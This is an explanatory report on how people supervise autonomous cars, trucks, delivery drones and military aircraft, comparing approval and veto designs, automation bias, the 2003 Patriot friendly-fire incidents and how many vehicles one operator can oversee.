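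Waymo is right that a raw count would be hard to interpret, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That proportion would exclude requests the car resolves alone. Waymo withheld it too, along with details of any crash or near-miss involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had no such incidents. An ideal disclosure would also give the number of wrong answers and how often the car caught them, since both issues were central to the Austin case.

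Differing definitions can make intervention figures hard to compare. In a footnote to the senator's original questions, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted that an anonymous former Waymo operator had reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while the company reported 21 "disengagements" for more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things, but the office called the reason for the gap unclear.

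California comes closest to an official measure. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A question that an agent answers in ten seconds would not count. Waymo objects that the measure can include ordinary traffic delays, and that only an expert review could establish whether a car needed help. The company still claims confidentiality for its routine stoppage data.

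California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes newer state rules that require companies to report immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking. These reports should reveal more about the problems that agents fail to solve quickly, but they will contain little about the cases where agents' help works.

### Freeways and the limits of asking

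On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a closed construction area on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV said Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May but the problem had recurred, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

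The department gave the cars' driving as its reason and did not blame remote agents. The case matters for supervision because the car normally initiates remote assistance. If its software does not recognise a closed lane as a problem, it will not request help, and no agent is watching who might notice. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so an agent's answer would be useful only if the car recognised the closure early or slowed down sharply.

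Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that it continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. On freeways, Waymo thus returned to using a supervisor in the car, who can see the cones and brake without waiting for a request.

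### Trucks, mines and military vehicles

Driverless trucks spend much of their time on roads where getting help is hardest. Aurora's remote agents, based in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, advise its trucks on problems such as an unusual road closure. The company compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. It chose not to give them remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, partly so that an intruder on the network could not use such controls. The drawback is that nobody can remotely move a truck that does not move on its own.

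A driverless truck that breaks down also has no one to put out warning triangles. US regulators have granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on the shoulder, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Todd Spencer, the president of a truckers' association, said the change relaxed safety standards. Aurora nevertheless planned to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

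Driverless trucks already do heavy work at mines and farms, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* mentions. Supervision can be simpler at a mine because its owner controls the roads and can keep people out of the trucks' working area, require every other vehicle to carry a tracking device, and halt all traffic when something goes wrong. A robotaxi company cannot control the cyclists and buses around its cars in this way.

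Military ground vehicles may have to cross rough land with no lanes or reliable maps while an enemy tries to jam the radio link. Direct control still suits slow work at short range, such as examining a suspected bomb, because the operator can stop and look before each movement. Over longer distances, the vehicle needs to do more by itself. Stopping is a poor fallback because a stationary vehicle is an easy target and a crew sent to recover it would be at risk.

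## How unmanned aircraft are supervised

An unmanned aircraft has to be flown at every moment, whether or not a person is paying attention. A ground vehicle can stop, even where stopping is dangerous, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and a hovering drone soon drains its battery. In most unmanned aircraft, a computer handles the fastest control tasks, and designs differ in how much of the rest they leave to people.

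### Three nested loops

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model proposed by Cummings and others that divides control of an aircraft into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in steady flight. The middle loop, navigation, takes it to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of dangerous areas. The outermost loop covers decisions about the mission and the payload, such as what to photograph or whether to drop a parcel.

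Each loop sets the goal for the one inside it. A decision to inspect a bridge becomes a route, the route becomes a series of turns, and each turn becomes many small changes to the motors or control surfaces. The inner loops also run faster. A small drone may correct its tilt hundreds of times a second, while its mission stays the same all day.

The innermost loop is the most critical and takes the most attention if a person works in it, so someone who supervises several aircraft needs to leave stabilisation and routine navigation to software. Checking the aircraft's health is part of all three loops. In an early set-up that Porat and colleagues studied, an operator spent about five minutes per aircraft comparing 13 readings with a paper checklist.

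The table shows how four kinds of operation usually divide the loops.

| Operation | Stabilisation | Navigation | Mission and payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown small drone | Flight controller, following the pilot's sticks | Pilot | Pilot |
| Large military aircraft flown by satellite | Autopilot for most of the flight | Pilot, often by setting a course or waypoints | Pilot and sensor operator |
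| Delivery fleet | Software | Software, though a pilot can intervene | The order sets the task; a pilot judges whether conditions are safe |
| Cooperating team | Software | Software on the aircraft, working together | Commander sets objectives and may approve the team's proposals |

Even a "hand-flown" drone needs a computer in the innermost loop, as the survey drone did. A typical camera drone hovers if the pilot lets go of the sticks. Many racing and attack drones do not hold their position, so their pilots have to steer constantly.

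### The satellite delay and the landing

A large military aircraft may fly thousands of kilometres from its pilot, with a satellite relaying the video and commands. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 km, so a signal travels at least 71,600 km up to it and back down. This takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The pilot's command takes the same time to return, so at least 0.48 seconds pass between an event and the aircraft's response. Video compression and ground networks add to this delay and can bring it to more than a second. Satellites in lower orbits shorten the signal's path considerably.

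A half-second delay matters little when a pilot is setting a new course at high altitude, but it matters much more just above a runway. If a gust lifts one wing, the pilot sees the tilt late and the correction takes effect later still, perhaps after the aircraft has begun to level itself. The correction then tips the aircraft the other way, and the pilot's next correction can make the swing worse.

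One way to deal with signal delay during takeoff and landing is to put a second crew near the runway. This crew handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link with almost no delay, and the distant crew flies the rest of the mission. The US Air Force long flew its Predator and Reaper aircraft this way. The other solution is automatic landing, in which the aircraft measures its own position and height and makes corrections on board. The US Army's Gray Eagle lands this way. Its operator can still decide when and where to land the aircraft, but doesn't have to steer it over a delayed link.

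### Delivery fleets beyond the pilot's sight

A delivery drone needs much less from its pilot. Drones from Zipline, an American company, do not need a person to steer them at any stage of a delivery. When a customer places an order, a drone leaves its docking tower, climbs to about 330 feet and flies at around 70 mph to a pickup point. It hovers there while a pod on a tether goes down to collect the goods, then delivers them the same way, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Zipline proposes up to 65,000 daily drone deliveries over Tucson*.

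Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, likewise describes individual flights as needing no human interaction. Its software plans the routes, checks the aircraft and handles common problems, while pilots at remote centres oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. They also make safety decisions about local weather and air traffic, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Wing does not state how many aircraft each pilot oversees.

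Trevor Wischnewsky, a pilot at its competitor Flytrex, oversees up to ten drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. He does not normally fly them, but he has trained to take over if necessary. He once brought a drone back when the wind rose seconds after take-off. The flight would have continued without him, so he was on the loop. Unlike Waymo's agents, he watches particular aircraft even when nothing is wrong.

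Ten aircraft is the peak for one pilot at one company, not a general limit. US police pilots have permission for fewer. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article sponsored by the drone maker Skydio, describes approvals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones. Las Vegas police received the first approval in September 2025. Police pilots may have more to do per aircraft, since someone has to watch the camera feed and decide what to look at next. The FAA has also given Wing a waiver for one pilot to operate several small aircraft. The agency's *Drone Normalization* (2026) still listed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight among its goals.

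Pilots can rely on automated systems to help keep drones apart. Around Dallas, where several companies fly in the same airspace, automated traffic management lets their drones share coordinates. Flytrex reported that nearly 10,000 of its flights a month overlapped with other operators' flights, in a press release carried by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). The figure does not show how often the system prevented a collision.

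Software on the aircraft also has to deal with urgent hazards. Bobby Healy, the founder of the Irish delivery company Manna, said in KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026) that no safety function should depend on a network, because networks can always fail. People on the ground supervise Manna's flights, but Healy said the drones must be able to avoid an obstacle without their help.

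Much larger fleets may follow. Zipline has asked for permission to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, as Walsh (2026) reports in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. The FAA was still taking comments on a draft environmental assessment in early December. Half of the flights would be in Tucson, and about 95 per cent would be between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. If each flight lasted, say, ten minutes, an average of nearly 690 drones would be over Tucson during those hours. With ten drones per pilot, Zipline would need about 69 pilots on duty there. This is why companies want each pilot to oversee more aircraft, and why a fault or storm that affected many drones at once would be harder to manage than one gust at take-off.

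### CODE and the cooperating team

Delivery drones avoid one another, but each delivers its own parcel. In a cooperating team, the aircraft divide a shared task among themselves and the supervisor directs the group. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed software for this in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. A denied environment is one where an enemy blocks communications or satellite navigation.

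Large drones at the time needed a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, plus many analysts. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set a goal of letting one person command six or more aircraft. The aircraft would assess their surroundings and recommend actions for the team. The supervisor could approve or reject a recommendation, or tell the aircraft to gather more data. These choices keep the supervisor in the loop for the team's actions, but only while messages can get through.

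Early flight tests of CODE took place at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. Real jamming could have endangered the aircraft, so the testers simulated it in software, as Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) explain in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*. If an aircraft came within range of a simulated jammer, the test software deleted its incoming messages before CODE could read them. To simulate the loss of GPS, it fed CODE a position that drifted away from the true one. The autopilot kept the correct GPS data throughout.

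In the tests, a small computer on each aircraft also blocked forbidden commands from CODE, including any command to terminate the aircraft. If the ordinary control link failed for longer than a set time, a switch disconnected CODE so that the aircraft could follow its normal procedures for regaining contact. A conventional crew, including a pilot and a sensor operator, remained responsible for safe flight. So although CODE could reduce the number of people directing the mission, the tests did not yet show that a team of aircraft could fly with so few people in total.

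Later trials at Yuma, Arizona, were more ambitious. In 2018, up to six real aircraft flew with as many as 24 virtual ones, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). A commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they searched for targets and carried out mock attacks, including on targets that appeared unexpectedly, while facing simulated air defences. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft worked with up to 14 virtual ones over four runs (DARPA, 2019). The targets, threats and countermeasures were virtual.

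The commander supervised the aircraft at the start of the 2018 missions. After communications failed, the aircraft pursued the same objectives without live direction. Nobody could approve or reject the team's next action, so the last human decision was one the commander made before the failure.

Earlier drones that lost contact went back to their last programmed mission. Drones with CODE could instead share information and respond to a new threat or target. This makes a team of drones more useful to a commander who has lost contact with it, but also makes its actions harder to predict. Someone who approves an objective rather than a fixed route may have to accept the drones' choices about targets that nobody had seen when the mission began.

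The trials are good evidence that a few aircraft could coordinate in flight under simulated jamming. They are weaker evidence about combat, partly because the test aircraft had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to use the software. DARPA's announcements also gave no figures for missed or wrongly chosen targets. Claims about larger teams need similar care. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that their company's software coordinated teams of 200 simulated aircraft.

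### Uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters

The US Air Force plans to buy about 1,000 uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany its fighters, according to Flying (2026). The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

The software on the Air Force's robot wingmen follows the division between inner and outer loops. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that Air Force officials distinguish "flight autonomy", which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from "mission autonomy", which carries out tactics. Engineers can then update the tactics without changing the safety-critical flight controls. In February 2026, Anduril announced that the YFQ-44A had used mission software from two companies during one flight (ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*, 2026). The separation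 protects the aircraft's stability, but a fighter pilot would still need to know how each version of the mission software behaves.

A person on the ground directed much of the early testing. Army Recognition reports that the YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground station on its first semi-autonomous mission. Controlling an unmanned aircraft from a fighter's cockpit is a further step, because the pilot also has to fly the fighter and perhaps fight.

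General Atomics announced in February 2026 that an F-22 pilot had commanded an uncrewed jet in flight over California. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, the jet was the company's MQ-20 Avenger, not one of the two new types. *Flying* reports that the YFQ-42A has also flown semi-autonomously alongside crewed fighters, but that does not by itself mean a fighter pilot commanded it. Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* said the YFQ-44A would work with crewed jets in the next phase of testing. By then, the aircraft had begun tests with inert weapons.

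These flights show that the aircraft can follow commands and run interchangeable software, but not yet how well a pilot can supervise several of them in combat. Much of the public information comes from the manufacturers, who are competing for production contracts.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine have much less time to deal with lost contact. The pilot usually flies by live video, but the link often weakens as the drone descends towards its target, because hills and buildings block the signal or a nearby jammer overpowers it. The drone may therefore lose contact with its pilot in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

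Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch of an attack by itself. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then follows that patch of the image from one frame to the next and steers the drone to keep it in view. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can continue because the camera and the tracking software are both on board.

While the link lasts, some designs let the pilot cancel the attack, which keeps the pilot on the loop. Once the link fails, the pilot is out of the loop. Suppose a pilot marks a truck 500 metres from the drone, and the drone flies at 25 metres a second. The attack takes 20 seconds. During that time the truck might pass behind a building, and the tracker might lose it or lock on to a similar vehicle. A civilian might walk up to the truck, or the soldiers inside might get out and surrender. Without the link, the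 pilot could not see or respond to any of these changes.

Here too, the pilot decides earlier, though usually only by seconds and about an object they have seen. This delegates much less than giving a CODE team an objective and letting it respond to targets that appear later. A longer guidance range helps against jamming, but marking the target from farther away increases the risk because the scene has more time to change.

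Ukrainian forces use drones with terminal guidance, but it is harder to establish how reliably these hit the intended target, because many of the published ranges and success rates come from firms that sell the guidance equipment. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. That estimate covers all drones, including those people steer all the way to the target, so it does not measure the effect of terminal guidance.

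Both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming cannot disrupt this link, and the pilot can watch and steer until impact. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and its spool reduces how much other equipment the drone can carry.

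## Approval before action compared with a veto during action

When jamming cuts the link to a drone with terminal guidance, the attack continues because the drone is designed to proceed unless the pilot vetoes it. If the drone needed final approval instead, the same jamming would stop the attack. A vehicle may receive no command because the link is broken, the operator is busy or nobody has noticed a problem, and it often cannot distinguish between these cases.

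Researchers who study operators call approval designs management by consent and veto designs management by exception. Approval is safer for many actions, but waiting for it can do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars held up traffic during the San Francisco blackout. A person who has to approve everything may also stop checking.

### The cost of silence

Suppose a vehicle proposes an action to its operator. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, q the chance that the operator answers in time, C the loss from a wrong action, and M the loss from missing a right one. Assume for now that an operator who answers in time judges equally well in both designs. The expected loss from proposals answered in time is then the same in both, so the designs differ only in the loss from proposals that are not.

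| What happens | Loss under approval | Loss under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, and the proposal was right | M | 0 |
| No answer, and the proposal was wrong | 0 | C |
| An answer in time | Same in both | Same in both |

An unanswered proposal costs (1 − p) × M on average under approval and p × C under a veto. A share 1 − q of proposals goes unanswered, so:

expected loss under approval − expected loss under veto = (1 − q) × [(1 − p) × M − p × C]

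Approval is better if the result is negative, and the veto is better if it is positive. For example, let p = 0.02, q = 0.9 and C = 100. If M = 1, the bracket is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and approval is better by 0.102 per proposal. If M = 5, the bracket is 4.9 − 2 = 2.9, and the veto is better by 0.29 per proposal.

The two designs are equally good when C is 49 times M, because there are 49 right proposals for every wrong one. A higher operator response rate q makes the choice of design matter less but does not change which one is better.

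The survey drone in the flooded valley has tasks suited to each kind of control. Approval suits the water sensor drop, because the drone can hover and try again if it misses a chance, but a sensor dropped in the wrong place is lost. For the route, a veto is better, since a badly chosen leg only adds a few minutes, while waiting for permission at every turn wastes the battery.

The error rate p may be higher for unanswered proposals than for the rest, because difficult proposals take longer to judge. If 6 per cent of the unanswered proposals were wrong, the second illustrative case would give 0.1 × (4.7 − 6) = −0.13, and approval would become the better choice. A designer who knows only the machine's overall error rate could therefore choose the wrong default. The formula also leaves out delay, which counts against approval because even a "yes" takes time to arrive.

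### If the design changes how well people judge

The assumption of equal judgement is harder to defend. At p = 0.02, an approver sees 49 good proposals for each bad one and may start approving them without checking. An operator with only a veto may miss the bad proposal because nothing forces them to look at it.

Let a be the share of wrong proposals that an operator who looks in time catches under approval, and v the share under a veto. If operators treat good proposals the same way in both designs, the difference in catching wrong ones shifts the comparison by q × p × C × (a − v), in favour of approval if a is larger and the veto if v is larger. With the illustrative numbers, the shift is 1.8 × (a − v). Where the veto led by 0.29, approval overtakes it if its operators catch about 16 percentage points more of the wrong proposals. Where approval led by 0.102, the veto overtakes it if its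 operators catch about 6 points more. Fairly small differences in how carefully operators check can therefore outweigh the difference in defaults.

### Consent and exception in experiments

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had twelve people each supervise four simulated attack drones. Three people used each of four designs. In three designs, the operator had to give the commands to arm and fire, with varying help from the planning display. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself once the rules allowed it. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box showed the target and a countdown, and the operator could veto the action. Each person ran two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

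The veto design had the best overall score, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. But in the busier mission it did significantly better than only one other design, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended postponing some targets. Operators using that design kept asking headquarters for extra time, even at the last moment, and neglected other drones while doing so. A request sent one minute before a deadline had about a one-in-eight chance of success. The result is stronger evidence against that planning aid than against human control of firing.

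Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by sending a red message with a sound alert. The drones destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier missions. The report's executive summary associates the veto design with more of these errors, but the statistical test found no significant difference between the designs. The most manual design also seemed to do poorly here, so having to press the button did not reliably stop people from firing on a cancelled target.

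Mitchell and colleagues did not test level 5 of the ten-level scale, in which the operator approves the computer's proposal, because they considered it similar to the levels they tested. Their experiment therefore compares a veto with giving the command oneself and omits the most direct comparison, between a veto and approval. They also cite an earlier study by Ruff and others, in which operators of several drones did better with approval (management by consent) than with either manual control or a veto (management by exception). The two results conflict, and groups of three people are too small to settle the question.

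In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots use the power of consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automated systems proposed to carry it out in an inappropriate way. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure.

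The pilots did worst when the instruction was sound but the automation was about to carry it out badly, and they were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The pilots were experienced professionals and had full power of approval. A drone operator who approves "inspect the bridge" could make the same mistake if the software also plans a low pass over a road.

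A supervisor with a veto has to judge when to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods describe an experiment with controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would handle only the exceptions. They call the timing problem the dilemma of management by exception. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that the aircraft need help, while one who waits for clear evidence may have too little time left to intervene effectively. Requiring approval before action fixes when the supervisor must decide, but Olson and Sarter's pilots show that the decision may still be uninformed.

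### Automation bias

One reason people let bad proposals through is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission), which is the natural failure under a veto. It can also lead a person to follow the machine's bad advice (an error of commission), which is the natural failure under approval.

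*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others with only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong step, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

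Trained operators may do better than students, so these percentages are only a rough guide. If approvers in the illustrative example let through 65 per cent of the wrong proposals they looked at, those mistakes alone would produce an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.65 × 100 = 1.17 per proposal, about four times the larger of the two differences between approval and veto.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) argue that military systems should require the operator's consent before acting, because this keeps the operator active and so reduces automation bias. They would rely on a veto only when almost no time remains. They report no experiment, and the pilots' missed conflicts suggest that requiring consent is not enough by itself. Their other suggestion looks more promising. The display would show the steps behind a decision and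 make the operator criticise the plan, ask "what if" questions and prepare for things going wrong.

### What people add to an automated planner

Cummings, How and colleagues tested a planner with a "what if" tool in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. This appears to be the search experiment that Cummings and Thornburg summarised, but this paper gives a fuller account of where human help did and did not matter.

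Each participant supervised a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone in 10-minute missions. The vehicles divided tasks through a kind of auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. About every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button lit up when a better schedule was available. The operator could compare it with the current one, ask the software to fit in a particular task, and then accept a new schedule or keep the old one. The vehicles received a new set of tasks only after the operator approved it, so the operator was in the loop for each new plan.

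For comparison, one operator simulated perfect obedience over 27 runs, opening every proposal when prompted, accepting it (usually within half a second), and never adding a search task.

| Task | Result when people guided the planner |
|---|---|
| Searching an area | Up to 30 per cent more covered, but no significant gain at 120-second intervals |
| Finding targets | Up to 50 per cent more found, with gains at every interval |
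| Tracking targets already found | No measurable gain; the software kept track 79 to 99 per cent of the time |
| Neutralising hostile targets | No significant difference |

Human input helped when a person could guess where a target might hide or see that an area was worth searching again. Tracking depended on fast calculation, and the armed drone followed simple rules to stay near its target until the operator released a weapon. Under other conditions, such as more targets or poorer sensors, people might have helped with tracking too.

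The figure of 50 per cent applies only to the nine of 31 participants who consistently looked at new plans when the system prompted them. Cummings and colleagues left the other 22, who performed significantly worse, out of the comparison. The experiment therefore shows what good collaborators can achieve, and an employer should not expect the same from every operator.

Comparing the nine participants with the obedient operator also helps distinguish thoughtful approval from rubber-stamping. Both had to approve every plan. The participants changed about 30 per cent of the plans and could send vehicles to places the planner had neglected. Some of their advantage came from using that power rather than from better checking, but the obedient operator had the same powers and gained nothing from them.

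### The Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, not an unmanned vehicle, but its crews face the same choice between approval and veto with far less time. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, classes the Patriot as an approval system, which does not engage a target until the operator confirms it. Mitchell and colleagues write that it often runs at the veto level. Both descriptions can be right, because a crew can set the system to wait for a firing command or to engage automatically.

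On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

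The board thought the computer's classification criteria were too broad and criticised the crew's training for focusing too much on reacting quickly and trusting the system. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

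A person decided to fire on the Tornado, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. The crew got most of their information about the threat from the computer that had misidentified it. They also believed that a missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed extremely dangerous.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a safeguard at the time, but the system was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically. In Scharre's account, when a false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision. Standby was the last barrier to an automatic launch, so the system fired without a separate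 order.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and described its operation as largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack. In the Iraq war, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Those numbers affect p. Suppose the system correctly flagged all nine missiles and wrongly flagged one flight in every 10,000. Even with that low error rate, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all its alarms would be wrong.

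The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. That addresses White's death more directly than the loss of the Tornado, where the operators already decided whether to fire but lacked the information to decide well.

### Mixed designs

The loss formula applies to one kind of action at a time, so a single vehicle can use approval for some actions and a veto for others. The usual starting point is to require approval for irreversible actions. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, the operator had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve the weapon release, while automation determined when the vehicles refueled. An unnecessary refueling trip does little harm, but a vehicle that waited for approval might run out of fuel.

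Inaction can be irreversible too, so irreversibility alone is not a complete test. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, shoots at missiles that are seconds from a ship. Nahavandi describes it as searching, tracking and firing by itself once a person has activated it, with an abort button for the supervisor. Waiting for approval could lose the ship, so M is at least as large as C. Law and military policy put further conditions on such weapons.

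Approval also becomes harder as vehicles make more decisions among themselves. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) recommend central control for mission-critical swarms, partly because people can approve some functions and supervise others from a central station. In a search and rescue mission, for example, a person might use a camera feed to identify a victim's exact position while the software handles other work. They consider approval virtually impossible in a fully decentralised swarm, where behaviour emerges from many local exchanges.

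They rate the different arrangements qualitatively, and they also rate hybrid systems low for human involvement. That rating may be too pessimistic for small teams. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, the four vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, but one person approved the task list.

Authorising limits in advance reduces the number of requests an operator has to approve. The survey drone's operator might let it take any route inside a marked area, as long as it stays below a set height and keeps enough battery to get home. The drone flies on within those limits unless she objects, and it needs her approval to go beyond them. Baum and Laux point out that the operator is then judging whether the permitted range is acceptable, rather than whether one decision is.

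Good limits make silence less dangerous. In the illustrative case with M = 1, approval leads by 0.102, but limits that cut the harm of a wrong action from 100 to 20 would put the veto ahead by 0.058. However, limits cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. For example, a marked area that was empty in the morning may have a rescue helicopter in it by noon.

A timed default determines what the vehicle does if the operator doesn't respond, and it can be something other than the proposed action. For example, a drone might hover for ten seconds and then fly home by a route the operator has already approved. A very short timer gives the operator no real chance to veto the action, but a long one brings back the delay of waiting for approval. An operator with four drones could spend most of a thirty-second timer on another aircraft.

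If the veto timer runs while the communications link is down, the operator cannot veto the action. A safer rule is to count silence as consent only after the vehicle receives confirmation that the proposal reached the operator's screen, although this does not show that the operator read it.

Too many different rules create a new source of mistakes. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force research in which operators assigned new imaging tasks to simulated drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. They finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Similar levels again worked better in a follow-up with a heavier workload, where operators also made mode errors, acting on a false belief about what the automation was set to do.

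Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments from task to task could cancel the benefit of automation. A design that mixes approval and veto therefore needs a division between them that an operator can remember under pressure. A rule that the vehicle needs approval before it drops anything is easier to remember than a separate setting for each leg of the route, each camera and each kind of alarm.

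## How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator with four drones can miss the chance to veto one drone's plan because she is busy with another. How many she can supervise depends mainly on how often each drone needs her and for how long. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme define two measures in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Neglect time is how long a vehicle normally performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long, on average, a person must attend to the vehicle to restore or maintain acceptable performance. Together they give an estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise at acceptable performance.

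### Calculating fan-out

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone works well for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its operator's attention. Once she has helped it, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough time to help four other drones. Counting the first drone, she can supervise five:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

This operator never rests, and no two of her drones ever need her at the same moment. In practice some drones will have to wait, so Cummings and colleagues added waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds per interaction, the answer falls to three:

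fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

The correction is a rule of thumb, because a drone waiting in a queue takes none of the operator's time. She could still attend to five drones, but each would spend part of every cycle circling, stopped or off course. The lower figure allows for that lost performance.

Vehicles wait mainly because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed that they need help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) also lists the time the operator takes to understand and solve the problem, but the formula above already counts this as interaction time.

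Slowness to notice events mattered more in a simulation reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008). Allowing for the time vehicles spent waiting cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of events. A highly automated veto design should have shortened the queues, but slowness to notice still cut the prediction by 36 per cent. A 36 per cent cut would reduce the illustrative five drones to about three, and a 67 per cent cut would leave fewer than two. The data appear to come from the experiment with four simulated attack drones, in which only three people used each design, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

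### What operators managed in simulations

Researchers in this field often cite figures of four to five vehicles for a person who controls their missions and up to twelve for a person who only supervises them. Porat and colleagues trace both figures to papers from 2007 and note that both are based on the assumption that software flies and navigates the vehicles.

The figure of twelve vehicles per person comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about what was happening. Even twelve may be too many for ordinary drones, since a missile never has to land, recharge or send back video for someone to study.

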